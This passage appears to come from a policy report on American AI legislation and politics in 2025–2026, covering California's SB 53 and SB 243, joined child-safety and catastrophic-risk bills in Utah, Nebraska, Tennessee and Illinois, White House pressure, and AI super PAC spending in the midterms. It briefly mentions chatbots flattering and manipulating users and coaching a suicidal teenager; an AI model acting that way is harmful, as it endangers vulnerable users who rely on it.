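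SB 243 could nevertheless cost a company more to break than SB 53. If a company violated SB 243 once for each of a thousand users, and each user could prove an injury, together they could claim at least $1 million. The state can recover at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, however dangerous the model. SB 243's minimum award also helps people whose injuries are real but hard to value in money, and its coverage of legal costs makes it easier for them to find a lawyer. A family whose child had died would normally claim far more than $1,000 in actual damages.

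Both laws leave existing remedies in place, so victims of either kind of harm can still sue for negligence. SB 53 might help them, because if a company published a promise to test for a danger and then did not do so, a victim's lawyers could cite the promise as evidence of what the company thought reasonable. The legislature also wrote in its findings that public safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty under the law.

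Newsom's decisions therefore correspond more closely to how strict each bill's duties were than to the kind of harm it addressed. He vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from releasing products that were too dangerous, and signed SB 53 and SB 243, which mainly require notices, reports and protocols. This fits the idea that he judged AI bills by their cost to the industry. The four bills test that idea more fairly than the 2024 bills alone did, because he signed one and vetoed one for each kind of harm. SB 243's private right of action is the clearest exception, since it exposed companies to costs that SB 53 did not.

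### Could child-safety tests also reduce catastrophic risk?

In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, published a month after the veto, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media argued that if a company has to test a car seat before selling it for children, it should have to test a chatbot too. He preferred the original AB 1064, with its safety audits, to what he called the "watered-down" bill that Newsom rejected. He thought that if companies routinely had to look for the harm their products could do, the benefits would reach well beyond children.

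Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, supports a similar approach because building in safety from the start can guard against risks nobody has thought of yet. She also points out that adults are as vulnerable to flattery and manipulation by chatbots as children are. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that separate laws for separate risks will become a patchwork. He would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies that also cover risks to children.

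Weiss's argument is stronger for auditing as an institution than for the tests themselves. Testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager does not show whether the same model can help someone make a virus. Child-safety tests would also normally happen before a product goes on sale, whereas some of the dangers SB 53 addresses could arise while a company is still using a model internally. But both kinds of test need independent experts with access to the model and a regulator able to act on what they find. If a state had already set up such a system for chatbots, extending it to cover biological weapons would be easier than starting again.

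California came close to trying this. All three bills included independent audits at some stage, but the legislature removed them. People worried about children and people worried about catastrophe lost the same tool in the same year, and there is no sign that either group gave it up to help the other. Companies' resistance to outside inspection seems a better explanation, at least for SB 53 and SB 243, which lost their audits as their authors made concessions to industry.

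Weiss also made a more modest claim, that concern about children has brought safety into the debate about AI, "as opposed to just, how do we win the race against China". This is plausible, but SB 53 isn't evidence for it. The bill originated separately in Newsom's working group, and the published arguments for it were about catastrophic risk.

### The bills on automated decisions

Bills on other present-day harms fared worse than those on chatbots. AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's new bill on software that makes important decisions about people, such as hiring, stalled in the Senate at the end of the 2025 session, as AB 2930 had a year earlier. SB 7, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that it put broad notice requirements on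 businesses using even harmless tools. He had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

The difference may be partly due to who has to comply. SB 243 applies to companies that offer companion chatbots, and SB 53 to a handful of frontier developers. A law on automated decisions would apply to employers throughout the economy, most of which do not build AI, so it has many more potential opponents. The harm is also harder to see, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, whereas parents whose children had died were speaking publicly about chatbots. Unions backed SB 53 and lost SB 7, but nothing suggests that they traded one for the other.

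These failures make it hard to claim that present-day harms as a group gained or lost from attention to catastrophic risk. In the same few weeks, the governor signed a mild chatbot bill and vetoed a strict one, and neither bill on automated decisions became law. Campaigners against biased hiring had good reason to feel neglected in 2025, but the successful chatbot bill competed for lawmakers' attention as much as SB 53 did.

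### From the legislature to the ballot

That autumn, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on AI and children rather than wait for the bill Newsom had promised. Californians can pass laws by popular vote if enough of them sign a petition to put the proposal on the ballot. OpenAI proposed a competing measure, and in January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into one.

OpenAI was then defending itself against the Raine family's lawsuit, which supporters of AB 1064 had used to argue for the bill. The merger removed Common Sense Media's risk of an expensive campaign against a well-funded rival, but it also gave OpenAI, a company the measure would regulate, a say in the wording. Child-safety groups could evidently ally with AI developers as well as with people worried about catastrophic risk, who had themselves found an ally in Anthropic.

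Besides the ballot, legislation was still an option. The assembly struck AB 1064 from its files on 22 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. But Legiplex's *Companion chatbots* lists two later bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, both titled "Companion chatbots: children's safety".

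## State bills of 2026 that join child safety to catastrophic risk

California's legislators had addressed catastrophic risk in one bill and chatbots in two others. Early in 2026, legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois put both subjects into the same bill, as Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported. None of these combined bills became law. Nebraska and Tennessee passed separate chatbot bills, and Illinois passed a separate bill on catastrophic risk. Utah also considered a separate chatbot bill, but it failed.

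### What Utah's bill required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January and modelled it on SB 53. The version that reached the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), put most of its duties on developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, and those that ran a popular chatbot would also have needed a child protection plan.

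The second plan was structured much like the first. In each, the developer had to explain how it assessed and addressed risks, used outside evaluators and responded to incidents. As in SB 53, companies decided for themselves what to promise.

| | Catastrophic risk | Child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a plan | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with a chatbot that has a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors |
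| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a single minor |
| Published before release | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days |
| Regular reports to the state | Every three months, on models used internally | None |

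A chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense, so Fiefia defined harm to children by comparison with a person. A chatbot's behavior met the definition if a human who behaved the same way would count as having intentionally or recklessly hurt the child. The definition included self-harm by the child.

Under the child-safety half of Utah's bill, a company that built a companion app on another company's model would have needed no plan, however many teenagers used it. The bills in the other three states closed this gap by putting duties directly on large chatbot providers. Utah's 24-hour deadline also seems not to have applied to a chatbot coaching a suicidal teenager, because it covered only "critical" incidents, which the bill defined in terms of frontier models.

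The state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation of either half of the bill and up to $3 million for later ones. Employees who reported a threat to the public or to a minor could sue an employer that punished them for it and win reinstatement, damages and twice their lost pay. The bill gave families no new right to sue but left their existing remedies in place.

### Why the sponsors joined the two subjects

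Fiefia told Deseret News (2026) that HB 286 and his separate chatbot bill came "from the same place", which was that AI was already shaping children's lives. The suicide of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, inspired HB 286, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). His death explains the bill's child protection plan better than it explains the rules on biological weapons. In Nebraska, the Republican state senator Tanya Storer justified both halves of her bill, LB 1083, by citing the same suicide and reports that people had used AI to plan weapons and cyberattacks, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026).

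It is not clear who first suggested combining the subjects, but the most likely candidate is the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that had supported SB 53. Its policy analyst Andrew Doris testified for Storer's bill and briefed an official advisory council on Tennessee's. The Illinois and Tennessee bills had the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and the same revenue thresholds, so their sponsors probably worked from a common draft. But Fiefia's press release, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credited child-safety groups as well as AI experts.

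There was also a tactical reason to combine the two subjects. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), Doris argued that the Tennessee bill qualified for this kind of exemption because it concerned child safety and transparency and did not regulate how companies build their models. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, replied that the exemption did not cover the bill's public safety plans, its disclosures about catastrophic risk or its fines for frontier developers. NetChoice had the better reading of the order, so combining the subjects could protect at most the child-safety half of the bill.

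### The White House and HB 286

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, which in Utah means holding it on the calendar without a vote. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

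They gave no reason beyond the administration's "AI Agenda". A source told Axios that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the Utah Senate, said that the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked. The administration usually complains that companies face a patchwork of state rules. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an advocacy piece, points out that Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had praised New York's governor for moving her state's law closer to SB 53. Fiefia had started from SB 53, so the complaint applied less to his bill than to most, although no other state had yet required the child protection plan in his bill.

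The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee on 3 March and filed it among the failed bills three days later. The timeline in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), from the legislation tracker PRIA, shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The House had circled the bill before the memo arrived, but the officials' private calls may have begun by then.

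Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, shows that dropping catastrophic risk would not have guaranteed success. It passed the House 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader who had received the White House memo about HB 286.

More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March asking him to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, distinguished between companies developing models to compete with China and companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and said he would act against the second, a position that defended only the child-safety half of the bill.

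In June, Fiefia defeated an incumbent state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, but voters in a primary weigh many issues, and the result does not show that they were rewarding him for HB 286. By December he was planning to bring the bill back. At a debate that month, however, he wanted to divide the subjects it had joined, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states keeping authority over matters such as children's online safety, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

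### Nebraska and Tennessee drop the catastrophic half

Storer's bill in Nebraska had a mixed group of supporters. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists, among others, the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and a representative of the state's attorney general. Nobody testified against the bill at the hearing on 9 February.

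The same committee heard a milder bill that day, LB 1185, which covered only chatbots. It required them to tell minors that they were not human, avoid sexual content and refer users who talked about suicide to a crisis service. Google supported it, as did Tech Nebraska, which is part of the state chamber of commerce. Tech Nebraska opposed LB 1083 in an online comment, calling its mechanisms "overly broad" and warning of conflict with federal efforts. This is some evidence that adding catastrophic risk gave opponents more to object to. But LB 1083 also had stricter rules for chatbot companies, which would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents, so Tech Nebraska might have preferred LB 1185 anyway.

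In March the committee voted 7 to 0 to advance LB 1083, but only after replacing its entire text with that of another chatbot bill, LB 939. The new text had nothing on catastrophic risk and was much stricter about children. It barred minors from chatbots with human-like features and required companies to put users' well-being ahead of profit. Unlike the original LB 1083, it also let users and parents sue, for $100 to $10,000 per incident or for their actual losses if these were greater.

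The amendment benefited only one part of the alliance. The Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference had also testified for LB 939, so they still had a bill they wanted, while the Secure AI Project lost the rules on frontier developers. None of them gained a law from it, because the legislature shelved LB 1083 on 17 April. As in California, the chatbot bill that survived was the one technology companies could accept. Legislators had added parts of that milder bill, LB 1185, to LB 525, which passed 49 to 0, according to PRIA's *Nebraska LB525* (2026).

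In Tennessee, the Republican state senator Ken Yager introduced SB 2171, which required public safety plans from frontier developers and child safety plans from chatbot providers. On 7 April he told a Senate committee that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill "at the suggestion of the White House". He said the bill now regulated "only chatbots", according to Axios. White House officials also spoke to legislators in Nebraska, but it is less clear that they caused the amendment there.

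The concession was not enough to pass Yager's bill. The committee advanced it by 6 votes to 3, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing. But on 15 April the Senate sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

The next day the House passed its own version by 94 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). This was the largest majority for any of the joined bills, but it is weak evidence that joining child safety to catastrophic risk won votes. The Senate had already stopped its version, so House members risked little by voting yes. It is also unclear how much the House text still required on catastrophic risk. Earlier amendments had narrowed the definition of such risk without removing it, according to StateScoop, and the House adopted another amendment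 on the day of the vote. Tennessee's legislature also passed a separate chatbot bill, SB 1700.

### Illinois and New York pass laws without child safety

In Illinois, the Democrats Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech introduced bills in the Senate and the House that required public safety and child protection plans. Didech's bill, HB 4705, also required outside audits of large frontier developers. Neither bill got out of committee. In May, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight AI bills on subjects including consumer protection and education (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*).

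SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was the catastrophic-risk bill that became law, signed in July 2026. Like SB 53, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but it also requires independent audits every year from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that SB 53 and New York's law both lost their audit requirements before they were signed.

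Illinois's SB 315 does not seem to have kept child safety provisions. CSIS found that all the state frontier bills it compared, including SB 315, covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control. Most also covered loss of control over AI. CSIS did not list harm to children among the risks in any of them. Illinois therefore kept the catastrophic risk provisions, which Nebraska and Tennessee had removed from their joined bills.

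New York's RAISE Act was a catastrophic-risk law from the start. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating with its sponsors for a version closer to SB 53. They dropped the outside audits, which had faced fierce opposition, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, leaving limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fiefia chose the same limits for Utah. CSIS notes that the act, unlike most of the laws it compared, does not protect whistleblowers. Hochul kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

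### More votes or a larger target?

The table shows how far each joined bill got and what happened to the nearest alternative.

| | Joined bill | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 8–0 in a House committee; no floor vote | Chatbot bill passed the House 68–1, failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Nebraska | 7–0 in committee, after the catastrophic half had gone; shelved | Chatbot rules passed 49–0 as part of another bill |
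| Tennessee | House 94–0, after amendments; died in the Senate | Chatbot bill passed |
| Illinois | Stuck in committee in both chambers | Catastrophic-risk bill passed |

The joined bills won some votes by wide margins, but so did chatbot bills without any rules on catastrophic risk, and California, New York and Illinois passed catastrophic-risk laws without adding child safety. There is therefore little sign that joining the two subjects won either one votes it could not have won alone. Joining them probably got catastrophic risk a hearing in Republican legislatures, with family and church groups testifying in favour. ARI and others also presented HB 286 to the public as a children's bill, which made the White House appear to oppose child safety.

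The argument that joining the two subjects created a larger target is stronger, but it applies mainly to the rules on frontier developers. When opponents forced changes in Tennessee, legislators removed those rules and kept the ones on children. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would similarly override state rules on frontier developers while preserving those that protect minors. Child safety rules could also fail with the rest of a joined bill, as they did in Utah, but legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee had other chatbot bills to pass.

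A bill on catastrophic risk alone would not necessarily have done better in these states. The White House objected to bills modelled on SB 53, and a bill without child-safety provisions would have lacked even the partial protection of the child-safety exemption. Federal pressure also extended beyond joined bills. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI Bill of Rights backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

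Party control explains the results better than the bills' contents do. The three states that enacted catastrophic-risk laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures, over which a Republican White House had less influence. Illinois partly tests this explanation, because its bills joining the two subjects failed without any reported pressure from Washington, while SB 315 passed. This suggests that joining the subjects was at best unnecessary there. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on four states and a single year of legislation.

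### Colorado's law on discrimination

The joined bills had no provisions on other present-day harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. No civil rights organisation or union testified for Storer's bill in Nebraska. Utah had separate bills on non-consensual deepfakes, which were advancing while HB 286 was stuck, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

Colorado's 2024 act, which required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, did much worse. The legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026 and had repealed it by July, so it could have protected few people, if any.

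Nothing suggests that Colorado gave up its act in favor of child safety or catastrophic risk. Businesses had opposed the act from the beginning, and it was the only state law that Trump named in his executive order. But the order also shows that sympathy for children did little for victims of discrimination. In it, Trump told his advisers to spare child-safety laws and used Colorado's act as his example of what was wrong with state regulation.

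## Campaign groups and election money in 2026

While state legislators were debating these bills, two networks of political committees put $50.7 million into the 2026 congressional primaries, according to an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). One network wanted lighter rules for AI and the other wanted stricter ones. Some donors on the stricter side feared catastrophe, but the advertisements that reporters described from that side were about other things.

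### What the groups want

The table lists some of the main groups calling for AI laws, with an example of how each has reached beyond its main concern.

| Group | Main demand | Reach beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Laws on frontier developers | Backed California's stricter chatbot bill |
| ARI | Safeguards on AI, including frontier models | Promoted Utah's joined bill as a children's bill |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence | Signed the June 2025 letter with unions, artists and parents |
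| Common Sense Media | Protection for children | Supported SB 53; merged its ballot measure with OpenAI's |
| ParentsTogether | Protection for children | Its campaign arm supported SB 53 |
| SEIU California | Protection for workers | Supported SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Safeguards for children, workers and creators | One member group signed the June 2025 letter with the Future of Life Institute |
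| Irreplaceable | A halt to frontier AI development | Says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that grew out of campaigns for children's safety online. Its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (Alliance for Better Future, 2026), came with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had hurt their children. Its policy council has representatives from nine organisations, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The group said it would spend at least eight figures in 2026, but the source of the money is less clear.

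Around the start of December 2026, Irreplaceable, a newer group, began a seven-figure campaign modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Phil Aroneanu, the group's director, argues that Congress moves slowly and needs time. People who mainly want laws on chatbots or jobs could accept that argument without believing that AI might cause extinction.

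Money and staff also connect causes that seem separate. Cryptocurrency fortunes pay for some of the campaigning on AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute its largest donation in 2021, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, a committee focused mainly on AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who had led ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First, the election network that favors stricter AI regulation.

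Some campaigners reject AI companies' money, whatever its purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts both OpenAI and Anthropic as part of "Big AI". It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the election, and calls the donations an attempt to buy political influence.

### The statement on superintelligence

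The clearest sign of an alliance across parties came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

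A short preamble listed worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. This is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended. It also went further than the 2025 alliance against preemption, whose members agreed only on what they opposed.

But signing cost these people very little, and the congressional elections a year later made party loyalty much harder to set aside.

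### Two networks and their donors

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. But policy non-profits can give to super PACs and don't have to name their own donors publicly, so the filings show how much a committee spent more reliably than they show where the money came from.

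Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a federal framework for AI in place of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta and Google put more of their money into state elections. By August, state races had received more than $20 million in AI money, most of it from these two companies, according to a watchdog's figures in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

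Public First supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million that summer. Many people expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden this. Anthropic later said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

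Anthropic's restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if the company pays for policy staff and public education, other donors' gifts can go to elections instead. As with SB 53, Anthropic may also gain from rules that bind its competitors. A donor can believe in a rule and also benefit from it commercially, and the filings don't show how much each motive mattered.

### The Bores race

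The two networks spent $21.3 million, over two-fifths of their money for the primaries, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. The district is safely Democratic, so the June primary would in effect choose its representative. The table lists the main outside spending, as reported in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

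| Spender | Side | Amount | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, mainly through its affiliate Think Big | Against Bores | Over $8 million | Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, Brockman and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | Over $13 million | Public First's donors |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement |
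| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | His own money |

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds. In 2024 Fairshake spent over $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and the spending was a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry. Bores was a natural target because he had written a state law on frontier AI and wanted Congress to go further. His platform covered both catastrophic risk and a present-day harm, job loss. He proposed independent safety tests, a possible "kill switch" for a catastrophe, and payments to people who lost work to AI, funded by taxes on AI use and on shares in frontier companies.

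The advertisements were largely about subjects other than AI regulation. Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). NBC News quoted one advertisement claiming that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". Bores said he had left because he opposed that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, had supported Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy PAC responded with an advertisement saying that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat. Neither advertisement explained what the RAISE Act required.

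Lasher won on 23 June by 39 per cent to 35, with most of the votes counted. It is hard to say how much the AI money affected the result. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher had Bloomberg's money and the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Bores's odds on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national press coverage, so they may have helped him.

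Lasher and Bores both wanted to regulate AI, but Lasher emphasised present-day concerns. He wanted a national moratorium on building data centres and insurance for workers whose wages fell. In his victory speech he said he would take no cues from either of the "two big AI companies" on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". He also rejected the donors who had helped him by attacking his opponent.

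Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections.

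### What the donors chose to advertise

Donors worried about catastrophe had the money and the occasion in this election to turn the public's attention to extinction, but they seem to have chosen not to. In New York, Jobs and Democracy PAC campaigned on billionaires, and its name refers to jobs rather than safety. The Texas Tribune (2026) listed it among AI-linked groups that had generic names and ran advertisements in Texas that did not mention AI.

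Leading the Future was just as reluctant to discuss AI in its advertisements. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. A Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, another called Chris Gober, a Republican whom Leading the Future also supported, a "MAGA warrior". The closest reference to AI in the network's first advertisement for Gober, in December 2025, was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

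These are examples, and a count of all advertisements by subject might show a different pattern. But they fit the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last. They fit less well with those researchers' advice to talk about children and jobs, since advertisers in these races seem to have been more interested in party loyalty than in either.

Alliance for a Better Future began with a focus on children, but its election spending followed party lines. It spent about $2 million supporting four Republican Senate candidates, in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, according to figures in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). One of them, Susan Collins of Maine, had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban on state AI laws, so supporting her fits the group's stated aims. Its Kansas advertisement fits those aims less well, because it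 promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

In Michigan's Senate race, the conservative group spent just over $1 million supporting the Republican, Mike Rogers, even though it wanted AI safeguards and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed banning superintelligence. Bannon had signed a statement calling for such a ban, and the Institute for Family Studies had campaigned alongside the organisation that published it.

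Advertisers who discussed AI's effects focused mostly on data centres. Candidates and outside groups spent more than $45 million from January to August on advertisements mentioning them, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). That is nearly as much as the two AI networks spent on all the congressional primaries. The advertisements benefited Republicans and Democrats almost equally, and both parties complained mainly about tax breaks and electricity bills, which have little to do with chatbots, biased decisions or extinction.

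Campaign spending therefore gives little support to the distraction hypothesis, at least as a claim about voters. Fear of catastrophe led donors to spend heavily, but there is no sign that they ran many ads about it. This approach has a drawback for their own cause, because a candidate who wins by campaigning on immigration or billionaires has no particular reason to think that voters want a law on catastrophic risk.

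The candidates Public First supported are better evidence of what its donors wanted. It helped Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, win a seat in the House. It also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear-related risks, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency about generative AI.

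In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 opposing the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Larsen's committee had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. Donors associated with concern about catastrophic risk thus helped elect someone known for a law on a present-day harm, which most other groups in the safety alliance had done little to save. They may have supported him mainly because he was an experienced opponent of the industry, but he will be able to vote on both present-day harms and catastrophic risk.

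### The November results

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and six more governorships. Leading the Future could claim wins for 41 of its 48 congressional candidates, against 10 of 17 for Public First. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

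Competitive races are more informative. White counted twelve in which AI or crypto groups had spent money and news organisations had called a winner by the next morning. The candidate with more of the groups' support lost nine of them. However, most of the money behind the losing candidates came from crypto groups, and some of the AI money came from groups that wanted stricter rules. The clearest defeat for those who wanted lighter rules was in South Carolina, where a committee close to Leading the Future spent over $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

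Politicians who win with a network's money don't have to vote its way. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulation. McAdams, whom it also helped, called for federal guardrails. But Leading the Future may not need many loyal allies. As its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a law is easier than passing one.

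### An exit poll about two subjects at once

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited this result as a sign of how much AI had mattered. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* divides the same total into 23 per cent who answered "crucial" and 33 per cent who answered "major", but describes the question as being about data centres alone.

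Answers to a question that combines the two don't show which of them voters had in mind. A person angry about an electricity bill, a parent worried about chatbots and someone afraid of extinction could all have given the same answer. An electrician who hoped for work building data centres could have given it too, because calling something a major factor doesn't show whether it influenced voters for or against AI.

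The figure also doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports a similar result for "AI data centers", which were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Democrats might have won most of these races even if nobody had mentioned AI.

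Other poll questions better separate views of AI from views of data centres. In the NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which suggests that distrust goes well beyond data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed having data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

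Answers to open-ended questions probably undercount such distrust, since people tend to mention whatever comes to mind first. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks data centres stand for a wider fear of losing work to AI. He may be right about some voters, but he has a reason to hope so, because his group wants limits on AI as well as on data centres.

Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. Such measures can protect a town's water or limit noise. They would slow frontier AI only if developers could not build elsewhere.

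At least one candidate combined the two causes. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. It is unclear whether either position won him votes.

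## Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

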